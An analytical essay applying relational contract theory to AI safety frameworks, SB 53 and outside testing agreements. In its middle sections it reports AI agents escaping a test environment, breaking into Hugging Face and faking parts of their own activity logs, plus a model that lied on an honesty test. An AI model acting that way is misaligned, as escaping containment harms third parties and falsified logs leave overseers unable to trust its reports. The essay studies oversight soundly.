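Regulators can use low-powered enforcement as well. Intel gave computer makers advance technical details of its new processors so they could design machines around them. In 1998 three customers, Digital, Intergraph and Compaq, complained to the Federal Trade Commission that Intel had cut them off during patent disputes. The settlement barred Intel from withholding the details to gain an advantage in such disputes, but let it withhold them for other lawful business reasons or from potential competitors. The commission protected an existing flow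 of information and left the companies to decide what to build with it.

Not every judge has taken this approach. In *Tan v. Allwaste* (1997), a company that had declined to complete an acquisition faced a trial over whether it had failed to negotiate in good faith, even though it may simply have changed its strategy. In another case, Judge Richard Posner suggested that damages for bad-faith negotiation could equal those for breaking the final contract, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Gilson and colleagues consider both mistakes. Their theory is therefore partly a recommendation to judges, and a firm that relies on it cannot be sure that its judge will follow it.

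### Other reasons for the same terms

*The Private Order of Innovation Networks* (Jennejohn 2015) analyzed a much broader range of alliance agreements and found that many lacked braiding terms where the theory would predict them. It attributes this to the theory considering only one danger, a partner's opportunism, whereas collaborators face several problems, in a mix that varies from deal to deal.

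Two problems in research partnerships are leaks of valuable technology and poor coordination. Jennejohn, in *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory*, argues that the most obvious purpose of a committee that must decide unanimously is to give each side a veto. A company can use its veto to steer research away from areas covered by its own patents or its deals with other partners, or to contest a decision about who owns an invention. It can also stop a partner from licensing a jointly owned patent to a competitor, which American law would otherwise allow without the company's consent. A 2004 agreement between Genelabs and Gilead kept a patent committee running after the research program ended, when the companies no longer needed trust to support joint research.

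Partners who trust each other completely can still fail to coordinate. Boeing spread the design and production of its 787 Dreamliner across outside suppliers to introduce carbon fiber quickly and cheaply, and suffered repeated quality problems and cost overruns. When suppliers develop connected parts at the same time, one can get out of sync with the others and disrupt their work without cheating anyone.

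Jennejohn also tested braiding on American defense contracts, and the results mostly support it. The Civil War order for the ironclad warship *Monitor* depended almost entirely on personal relationships. The investor Cornelius Bushnell and the engineer John Ericsson won the order on a verbal commitment, after Ericsson promised to build the ship in 100 days for $275,000. When the Navy then demanded a clause requiring a full refund if the ship failed, the partners signed because a member of the Naval Board assured them that they would not suffer for it.

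By the end of the 20th century, the Department of Defense was using alpha contracting, a far more formal way to handle new technology. Normally, the department writes a statement of work, invites proposals and waits for suppliers to prepare them alone. In alpha contracting, it gives one supplier a list of high-level goals, and the two sides write the statement of work, the request for proposals and the proposal together.

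The Navy and Air Force used this process for the Joint Stand-Off Weapon, a missile that aircraft can launch from beyond the range of enemy defenses. A chart separated fixed requirements from those the supplier could help revise. The government and the supplier each had five key representatives on a board that approved every change to the draft contract. A second board dealt with costs, and a panel of senior officers and executives oversaw both.

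The department usually used alpha contracting with long-standing suppliers. The threat of lost business should already have been strong in those relationships, yet the two sides still built an elaborate formal structure. The department concluded from its studies that the process created trust that carried over into later work. This suggests that formal and informal enforcement can strengthen each other. However, the department was assessing its own process, and long-time partners may already have trusted each other. The missile program also copied its contract board from the boards that engineers use to stop a change in one part of a weapon from causing problems in another. That origin fits Jennejohn's point about coordination at least as well as braiding.

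These objections cast more doubt on why firms write such terms than on what the terms do. Even if a committee exists to give each side a veto, it still meets every quarter, and its members learn what the other side is doing. But if many alliances manage without braiding terms, the terms may add less than the Pharmacopeia contract suggests.

One reply is that braiding suits only certain markets. In Jennejohn's summary of later work by Gilson, Sabel and Scott, firms tend to write precise rules when the future is fairly predictable. When the future is less predictable but many firms make similar deals, they can use broad standards and rely on judges who have seen many such cases. Braiding is for deals that are unpredictable and too unusual for judges to learn from. Yet contracts also vary within a single market. A database of biotechnology alliances from 1995 to 2015 had more than 32,000 contracts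 among over 15,000 parties. Pfizer had 2,630 links to other companies, while most companies had one or two. A company with thousands of partners has more to fear from leaks than a start-up with one partner, and may want different terms.

Jennejohn disputes the theory's account of the courts too. In Jennejohn's reading of the cases, judges go beyond minimal intervention and combine several legal doctrines to deal with whatever has gone wrong. Partners also often send different disputes to different forums. For instance, a 2011 agreement between Janssen and Pharmacyclics divided disputes among two private procedures and the federal courts.

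### Contracts that nobody plans to enforce

Formal terms might help even if no court applies them. In *Scaffolding*, a study modeled on Macaulay's, Hadfield and Bozovic interviewed 30 California businesses about their important outside relationships. They found some of the businesses by cold-calling from a database and others through personal contacts. Nearly all the interviewees were senior executives, and the interviews lasted between 45 minutes and two and a half hours.

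Twelve small businesses that did not consider themselves innovative gave answers that matched what Macaulay had heard in Wisconsin. For example, a clothing manufacturer's order form did not allow cancellations. In practice, the manufacturer accepted them if production had barely started, and otherwise offered the customer a discount or looked for another use for the clothes. The parties judged what was fair by trade custom, without looking at the form.

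The other 18 businesses, which ranged from ten employees to 75,000, described relationships that mattered to their innovation. Many had spent heavily on lawyers and detailed contracts, and often went back to those contracts when problems arose. Yet they didn't expect to sue, because litigation was slow, expensive and bad for their reputations. One electronics executive said neither side intended to use their contract in court, but also said, "I cite contracts all the time". Like the smaller businesses, these companies relied on the threat of ending the relationship or damaging the other side's reputation.

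Hadfield and Bozovic attribute this to a lack of settled custom. Clothing manufacturers know roughly what to do about a late cancellation, but two companies developing a new device may honestly disagree about whether a version that is twice as fast and uses three times the power satisfies their agreement. Neither then knows whether it would be justified in walking out, or whether others in the industry would take its side. Contract law gives them a common method for deciding. Each can ask its own lawyer, and two lawyers trained in the same rules are more likely to agree than two executives arguing from their own interests. The contract works like scaffolding, supporting the relationship while the parties build it.

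Engineers or a trade association could also judge whether a company has broken its word, but they might reply that the industry has no view. A court has to decide, because a plaintiff who cannot prove a breach loses. This makes law useful in new fields even to companies that never sue.

The study's sample was small and not random, and the researchers added companies that they expected to be innovative. They did not collect the contracts. Some executives said they might sue over a loss that threatened the whole company, so the threat of court may have influenced them more than they acknowledged. The contracts also did not always settle what counted as a breach. One executive described a contract that barred a company from using its partner's technology to improve its own, and said it was "really not" resolved whether fixing a bug would count as an improvement.

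Braiding and scaffolding overlap, but they give formal terms different functions. In a braided contract, the terms supply information, and a court must be ready to punish a partner that withholds or misuses it. In the scaffolding account, the terms supply a shared language for judging breach, which they can do without a credible threat of enforcement. Braiding does not easily explain why some of the California companies signed memoranda of understanding that they knew no court would enforce. They did so because writing things down made their intentions clearer. But a shared definition of breach was no help to Emisphere while Lilly kept its project secret.

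A single contract can serve both purposes. The Pharmacopeia committee set benchmarks for the research and then reviewed the results against them, so the companies agreed in advance on what counted as progress and each could see what the other had done.

In the self-enforcement condition, braiding mainly raises *s*, the chance that others see a lapse, and scaffolding mainly raises *a*, the chance that they agree it was one. Raising either one increases the expected loss from a breach more when the other is high. In the invented example of a developer tempted by $400 million, the expected loss from breaking the vague clause was $270 million, with *s* at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5. Raising *a* to 0.9 adds $216 million. If better disclosure has already raised *s* to 0.9, the same increase in *a* adds $324 million and brings the expected loss to $729 million.

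## Where an AI safety framework differs from a braided contract

Pharmacopeia and Bristol-Myers Squibb wrote their contract for each other, but a developer writes its safety framework alone, and the people it is supposed to benefit never sign it. SB 53 requires reporting like that in a braided contract, but it supplies the other features of such a contract only partly or not at all.

| Feature | Pharmacopeia and BMS | A framework under SB 53 |
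|---|---|---|
| Identified partner | One named company, which negotiated the terms | The public at large, which did not |
| Information exchange | Quarterly reports, laboratory visits and inspection of data, in both directions | Edited summaries for the public, confidential reports for one state office |
| Mutual investment | BMS paid for the research and both companies worked on it | The developer pays for its own safeguards |
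| Switching costs | Rose for both companies over time | Fall mostly on customers |
| Settling disagreements | A joint committee, then senior executives | The developer interprets its own text, and the attorney general may sue later |
| Right to leave | BMS could stop the funding | Customers can leave, but nobody can opt out of the risk |

### A promise without a promisee

The promisee is the party that receives a promise and can object if the other side breaks it. BMS was a capable promisee because it had helped write the terms, understood the chemistry and was paying for the work. The public has none of these advantages.

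California's elected representatives did bargain over SB 53. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Governor Newsom signed the bill only after lawmakers had softened it to overcome industry resistance. But the resulting law left each developer to decide alone what to promise.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers two tests that help measure the gap. Accountability requires that outsiders can observe what an organization does, that a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that this body can impose consequences. Non-domination requires that the people affected by a decision can challenge, review and override it. SB 53 partly passes the accountability test, since developers publish risk summaries and the attorney general can take them to court. It fails the non-domination test because a Californian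 who thinks a developer's safeguards are too weak cannot sue under the act, demand a review or delay a release.

The public can't easily ask questions either. A developer must publish a way to contact it when it releases a model, but the statute, in AGORA's copy, does not require it to answer. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a portal where the public can also report incidents. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

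The two drug companies also became harder for each other to replace. Switching costs keep a party honest only if that party bears them. An AI developer's customers may bear them instead, because a business that has built its software around one model will find it expensive to move to another. Customers who can't easily leave are slower to punish a lapse, so the developer has less to fear from one.

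Developers do spend heavily on safety. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes OpenAI as saying that tighter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Such spending is a sign of effort, but it adds little to the deterrent because secure test environments remain useful to a company that has lost the public's trust.

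Informal enforcement is still possible despite these gaps, but someone other than the promisee has to do it. A large customer or a group of employees might understand the promise, notice a breach and have something to withhold. They would act for their own reasons, which may match the public's interest only loosely.

### Nobody to settle a disagreement

Unlike disputes on the Pharmacopeia committee, disagreements about a safety framework have no agreed procedure for resolving them. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

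OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. Before the release, no independent body could decide which reading was correct.

Precise thresholds do little to prevent similar disputes if the developer can decide afterward which models they cover. xAI's August 2025 framework barred deployment of a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

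Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When asked whether it had published new risk evaluations, Google first said the earlier ones applied. It later said it had done additional ones and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

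Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety policies and campaigns for stricter ones. A neutral judge might side with the companies in some of these arguments, but there was none, so each company acted on its own reading. This limits what premise 2 can achieve. Even if outsiders broadly agree on what a term means, their reading doesn't bind the developer unless they can also punish the developer for ignoring it.

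### What the reporting duties miss

SB 53's reporting duties are the part of the law most like a braided contract, since a court can tell whether a report arrived. Some of the reports are secret, but so were the findings of Pharmacopeia and BMS. The difference is that each company could act on what it learned, while Cal OES cannot cancel an order or withdraw funding. It can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, though it must first weigh trade secrets and security. The provision allowing this does not mention developers' summaries of the risks from internal use, which are the reports most likely to describe dangerous models before their release.

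In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of homeland security at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of its four categories apply only after serious harm has happened. Only the fourth, deception of the developer, could apply, but it excludes deception during tests and requires increased catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

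Arnold and Llerena found each part of the fourth category arguable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have tried every available route to a solution, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had hidden their actions. Mission Local later reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case for deception. But that evidence came from outside investigators whom OpenAI had chosen to admit, and it came weeks after the 15-day reporting deadline would have passed.

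KQED reports that the law's evaluation exception expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the text supports them. The exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack inside a closed environment, not whether they would break out and attack a real company.

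The requirement of materially greater catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or a billion-dollar loss. A lawyer could reply that a model able to break out and hack a company unprompted is exactly what a catastrophic cyberattack would need. Arnold and Llerena answer that most gains in capability increase that danger somewhat, so by this argument most of them would meet the requirement.

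The definition is also circular. The duty to report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but the developer decides whether an incident is reportable, and it often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive or has become more dangerous until somebody has investigated.

A report under SB 53 would have contained little in any case. The law requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what a reader would still want to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether earlier incidents should have warned it, and how soon it alerted the victim.

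The public learned about the attack anyway, because the victim caught it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. In other incidents, no victim notices or the developer doesn't admit responsibility. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. KQED notes that silence from other developers doesn't prove they have had no incidents.

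Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary disclosure can also backfire, because companies that disclose face more scrutiny than those that say nothing. They see a similar problem if the law requires developers to report the results of risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for the assessments, because a company can then avoid bad news by testing less. Gilson and colleagues feared that large damages awards could likewise lead a partner to hide its failures.

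These gaps leave *s*, the chance that outsiders see a lapse, lower than SB 53's long list of duties suggests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### The amendments OpenAI requested

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls OpenAI the first major developer to request changes. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for potential serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*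 (2026). It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around internal controls.

The first change would fill an important gap, because it covers unreleased models and applies even without an injury or a billion-dollar loss. But the passage that Engadget quotes calls only for monitoring, not for disclosing the findings to the public or even to the state. Developers would learn more about their own models through monitoring, but this raises *s* only if some of that information gets out.

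The definition is also narrow. It would exclude a model that escaped its test environment and moved through its developer's own network, even though the next escape might reach someone else's network.

OpenAI had something to gain from the request. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said that large companies may already have the systems to absorb such costs while competitors may not. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing summer. These motives don't make the amendments bad. A rule that binds every developer makes being careful less of a competitive disadvantage. A company that wanted to be careful would ask for such a rule, but so would one that wanted to slow down smaller rivals.

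Other proposals would do more to inform outsiders. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report events that would change what the government or public believes about the risks, for instance because they were unexpected or exposed a failed safeguard. Developers could file a brief notice first and a full account once they had the problem under control, and regulators could demand details. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a proposed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would give developers 72 hours to report after any of four triggers, three of which require no harm.

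### Testing agreements come closer

A developer's agreement with an outside evaluator resembles the Pharmacopeia contract more than the developer's safety framework does. Both parties to the agreement are identifiable and expert, and they often work together more than once. SB 53 accommodates these agreements, because giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment and so does not require a published report.

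METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) details the terms of one such engagement. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited them back so it could answer questions from their first report, and again so it could supply fuller data after they noted gaps in their second. It gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of what the agents had done.

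This back-and-forth is close to what Gilson and colleagues describe. In each round, the investigators learned what was missing, and OpenAI learned what they would do with sensitive material. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

But OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded earlier incidents, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. Mission Local points out that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. The investigators therefore could not judge whether managers had ignored warnings, which an outsider would most need to know to decide whether the company had broken a promise.

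OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the published report, except the investigators' description of the scope and terms of their work. The private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 excerpts in the public version. That version opens with a certification that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can trust an edited report more if its writers are free to say how heavily it was edited.

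METR depends on good working relationships with companies. It acknowledged that fear of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could have ended the engagement by not sending another invitation, and it could ask a different evaluator next time, while METR has only a few companies to investigate. Rising switching costs restrain both partners in a braided contract, but here they restrain the evaluator more.

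SB 53 does little to change this balance because it doesn't require developers to use outside assessors. A developer whose framework promises outside testing would break the law by dropping the testing, unless it amended the framework first. METR wants outsiders to have a larger role than SB 53 requires. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving and thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models and analyze their training data.

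Government testers have a stronger position, because no developer can replace the government with a friendlier one. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release under agreements with the three companies. The center had partnered with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and a spokesperson told Axios, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), that those partnerships continued under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record intentions rather than enforceable duties, so a company could probably stop cooperating without being sued.

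The public knows little about how this testing works. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that even the companies involved were relying largely on memory, and that the framework included no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

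Secrecy would matter less if the testers were clearly independent. In November, however, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the renamed center were informally reporting to a White House office. The government may well see more of what developers do than anyone else outside the companies, but other outsiders cannot tell whether a company has refused access or whether officials have overlooked a bad result for political reasons.

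Company-paid auditors may soon add another layer of oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the developers had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. How much the auditors help informal enforcement will depend on whether they can publish their findings and whether a company can dismiss an auditor who finds fault.

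### A promise that one side can rewrite

Premise 6 is that a developer cannot escape its promise by rewriting it. Neither company in the Pharmacopeia deal could change the research plan without the other's agreement, but a developer can change its safety framework on its own, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made important changes to theirs.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the rival had done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

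Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. In Version 2.2, which METR excerpted in December 2025, Anthropic wrote, "A Capability Threshold tells us when we need to upgrade our protections". Gallagher summarizes the policy as a commitment to put the matching safeguards in place or pause. In Version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the core commitment to pause development if it could not meet the safety thresholds.

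Google DeepMind's framework has expanded since its first version in May 2024, which covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. Version 3.0, from September 2025, also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment. But in the February 2025 version, the company warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

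The OpenAI clause is the closest of these to ordinary contract practice. Commercial contracts often specify in advance what happens if conditions change, and a partner who has read such a clause can't claim to be surprised. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met. It has to judge a rival's safeguards, which it may know only from the outside, when it stands to gain from finding them weak.

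A further problem is that Anthropic has two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its scaling policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the scaling policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the scaling policy, a voluntary document that Anthropic rewrote weeks later.

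This arrangement only weakly resembles braiding. It pairs a thin enforceable document with a rich informal one, but a thin compliance document gives outsiders little information about whether the company is keeping its informal promises.

The attorney general might also dispute the separation. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the scaling policy seems to fit that description whatever Anthropic calls it. Even if it doesn't, the act bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general, so Anthropic could break the law by claiming to follow its voluntary policy when it did not. Both arguments are inferences from the text of the act.

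The self-enforcement condition can accommodate revision. A developer tempted to lapse can now either break its promise quietly or change it openly. Outsiders will certainly see an open change, because SB 53 makes the developer publish it. What matters is *r*, the chance that they treat the change as a breach. If V is the present value of the loss when punishment is certain, the promise holds only if the gain, B, satisfies both

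B ≤ s × a × V and B ≤ r × V.

In the invented example, B is $400 million, V is $900 million, and the precise clause held because breaking it carried an expected loss of $486 million. Suppose *r*, the chance that outsiders would punish an open revision, is 30%. Revising the clause then carries an expected loss of only $270 million, which is less than B, so the developer rewrites it and releases the model. A precise promise that the developer can amend at such a low cost is no stronger than a vague one. To prevent the revision, *r* would have to be at least 0.44.

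Timing also favors the developer. On a literal reading of SB 53, a developer could change its framework on Monday, release a model under the new terms on Tuesday, and publish the new text and its justification almost a month later. It would have to summarize its risk assessments at the release, which might reveal the change, but outsiders would have no chance to object before the model was out.

### Honest learning or escape

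Developers have serious reasons to revise their frameworks. They wrote the first ones before anyone knew how to test for dangerous capabilities or how those capabilities would emerge, and Gilson and colleagues expect rigid rules to fail under that kind of uncertainty. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, thinks it is arguably a strength that SB 53 is not prescriptive, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards.

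Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gave a less obvious reason for rewriting it, which was that the old version put the company under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models had not reached the thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could be forced into a slowdown that would devastate its business while competitors kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

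His argument deserves weight because it identifies a drawback of strict promises that the simple condition leaves out. If the gain from a lapse is very large, a strict promise may lead the developer to interpret test results generously instead of acting cautiously, and outsiders find that much harder to detect than an open change of policy. A weaker promise could then leave the public better informed, provided the developer reports its results more candidly afterward.

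The first argument that companies revise their safety policies to escape commitments is based on timing. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient," because investors and computing providers would not tolerate commitments that interfered with returns. A year and a half later, the company with the strongest reputation for safety dropped its most demanding commitment.

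Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". That reason concerns the burden of keeping the promise rather than the danger the promise addressed. Anthropic also had competitors when it made the promise. It might fairly answer that it had hoped they would follow its example and had learned that they would not, but a company in a race could use that answer to excuse almost any retreat from its commitments.

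The direction of the changes supports neither account completely. KQED cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates developers, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. If companies were simply learning about the risks, some should have learned that their promises were too weak. But Google DeepMind has also widened the range of dangers it tests for. This is weaker evidence of good faith, because adding a category constrains a company less than promising to stop.

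Conduct that costs the developer money is more informative. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August 2026 OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until stronger controls were ready. OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment and may have had little choice, but a company that only wanted to escape its commitments could have read the test results more generously. Constantin reports that OpenAI is also rewriting its safety rules because of the breakout. Outsiders can judge this revision more easily than most because they know which failure prompted it and can check whether the new rules would have prevented it.

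Applying both versions of a framework to the same model would give better evidence. An outside evaluator could take the first model a developer releases after a revision and check whether the old text would have delayed it. If not, the developer probably didn't revise the framework to escape an immediate constraint. If it would have, the developer should be able to point to published test results or incidents that showed why the old requirement was mistaken. An explanation that mentions only competitors would suggest that the developer made the revision to escape the old requirement.

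A waiting period would also help. If a weaker rule applied only to models whose training began after the developer published it, the developer could not loosen its rules to release a model already at risk of failing them. It could still revise its rules as it learned from experience, and could tighten them immediately. SB 53 requires no such delay, but a developer could promise one in its own framework, and breaking that promise would be easy to prove in court.

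## Whether legal penalties weaken or strengthen informal pressure

If a developer promised a waiting period and broke that promise, California could make it pay a penalty. Customers and journalists might then punish the developer more because a court had confirmed the breach, or less because they thought the state had dealt with the matter. Economists call the second effect crowding out, and Premise 5 is that the law does not weaken informal enforcement in this way.

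The penalty by itself hardly matters. Let F be its size and q the chance that the state imposes it. With V again standing for the present value of the loss when punishment is certain, the self-enforcement condition becomes

B ≤ s × a × V + q × F.

In the invented example, the developer gains $400 million from a lapse on the vague clause and faces an expected loss of $270 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would raise that loss to $271 million if the state were certain to win, and a hundred such penalties would raise it only to $370 million. A company at the statute's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million about every 17 hours, and one with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that amount every 53 minutes.

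Small changes in how outsiders react matter more. If the law made them slightly less ready to call a lapse a breach, lowering *a* from 50% to 49.8%, that would cancel the fine's whole benefit. If the law instead raised *a* to 75%, the developer would keep its promise.

### Fines that made people behave worse

The best-known case of crowding out comes from ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where parents often picked up their children late and a teacher had to wait with the children. For *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) counted late arrivals for four weeks in 1998. Six of the centers, chosen at random, then began charging parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving ten or more minutes late.

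Those six centers had averaged 8 late arrivals a week each. They averaged 16 over the 12 weeks of the fine and about 19 in the four weeks after they dropped it. At the four centers that never charged a fine, the average fell from 10 to 8.

One explanation is that the fine turned a favor into a purchase. Parents who had felt they were imposing on a teacher could now buy extra care at roughly the going rate, since babysitters earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer an explanation that doesn't depend on guilt. The parents' contract gave no consequence for lateness, so parents might have feared that the center would do something serious, such as expel their child, if they were late too often. Once the center posted a fine, they had reason to think that a fine was the worst it would do. This fits the gradual rise in lateness over the first few weeks, as parents tested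 whether the center would do anything more, and it explains why they didn't become punctual again when the fine ended.

SB 53 might have reassured developers in the same way. Before it passed, a company that broke a safety pledge could not know how California would respond, and the vetoed SB 1047 had shown that legislators were willing to go much further. The new law specified the penalty. Unlike the parents, though, developers can see that harsher penalties may follow, since New York and the European Union have already set higher ones. Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

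Laboratory experiments have found crowding out in employment, too. Typically an employer offers a wage, and a worker who accepts it chooses how much costly effort to give. Without enforcement, many employers pay more and many workers do more than self-interest would dictate. Fehr and Gaechter, in *Do Incentive Contracts Crowd out Voluntary Cooperation?*, found that adding incentives could displace so much of this goodwill that the two sides together earned less than they did under contracts without incentives. Employers still preferred the incentive contracts, which gave them a larger share of the smaller total.

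Two decades later, Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, ran eight experiments to find out how this happens. Workers chose an effort level from 1 to 20. Each unit of effort earned the employer 35 points, and each unit above the minimum cost the worker 7. Employers could set a fine of up to 80 points for missing an effort target, or an equivalent bonus for meeting it. The largest fine or bonus could get a selfish worker only to level 12, so the last eight levels depended on goodwill. The pair's joint gain was 343 points at level 12 and 567 at level 20.

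Workers under an effective fine or bonus put in only as much effort as the incentive made worthwhile, although they were willing to do more when the contract relied on trust. This loss of voluntary effort persisted after the incentives ended and was largest when the same pairs kept working together. But workers responded to any given wage much as before. Effort fell mostly because employers who could use a fine or bonus offered lower wages.

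If this carries over to AI, the weakening may start with customers rather than developers. In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm stays honest because customers pay it a premium that it would lose by cheating. Customers who believed the state now guaranteed safety might stop paying a premium to developers with good records, who would then have less to lose by cheating.

### When some law makes people careless

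A legal remedy can also make people less careful about whom they trust. Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, had 154 students at Berkeley and Harvard play a game for small sums. One player, in effect a customer, decided whether to offer a contract, and the other, in effect a contractor, decided whether to perform it. Each earned 50 cents if there was no contract and $1.50 if the contractor performed. If the contractor broke the contract, a random draw stood in for a court. The contractor got $2.50 and the customer 20 cents if the draw favored the contractor. If it favored the customer, the customer got $1.50 and the contractor $1.20.

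With these payoffs, a contractor profits on average from breaking the contract unless the chance of losing in court exceeds 77%. But once that chance exceeds 23%, a customer gains from offering a contract even when they expect a breach, because the court will often make up the loss. Between 23% and 77%, the customer doesn't need to look for an honest contractor, and contractors no longer gain by being honest.

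In five of the six sessions, players changed partners after every round. For the first three rounds the researchers varied the chance that the court would act, with these results:

| Chance of enforcement | Contracts offered, out of those possible | Kept, out of those offered | Kept, out of those possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 51% | 26% |
| 50% | 93% | 32% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 86% | 86% |

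At 50%, customers offered nearly every contract they could, and contractors broke about two-thirds of them. But the comparison with 10% is shaky because almost all the contracts kept at 10% were at Harvard. At Berkeley, customers offered only eight contracts at 10%, and contractors kept one.

The later rounds give the theory more support. Bohnet and colleagues set the chance of enforcement at 10% for everyone in the last six rounds, and the share of contracts that contractors kept rose from 41% to 77%, even though breaking them was still more profitable. But customers remained so wary that players completed only 26 of a possible 69 contracts in the final round. Strong enforcement led to far more completed deals, although the people who did deal under weak enforcement were more honest.

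SB 53 could fall into the harmful middle, where the law is strong enough to make people relax but too weak to deter a lapse. This is less likely than in the game, because the court there compensated the customer, while a penalty under SB 53 compensates nobody who relied on the promise. The public therefore has no sound reason to stop checking. People would relax only if they overestimated the law, but many could, since few will ever read the penalty clause.

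### Formal terms that helped

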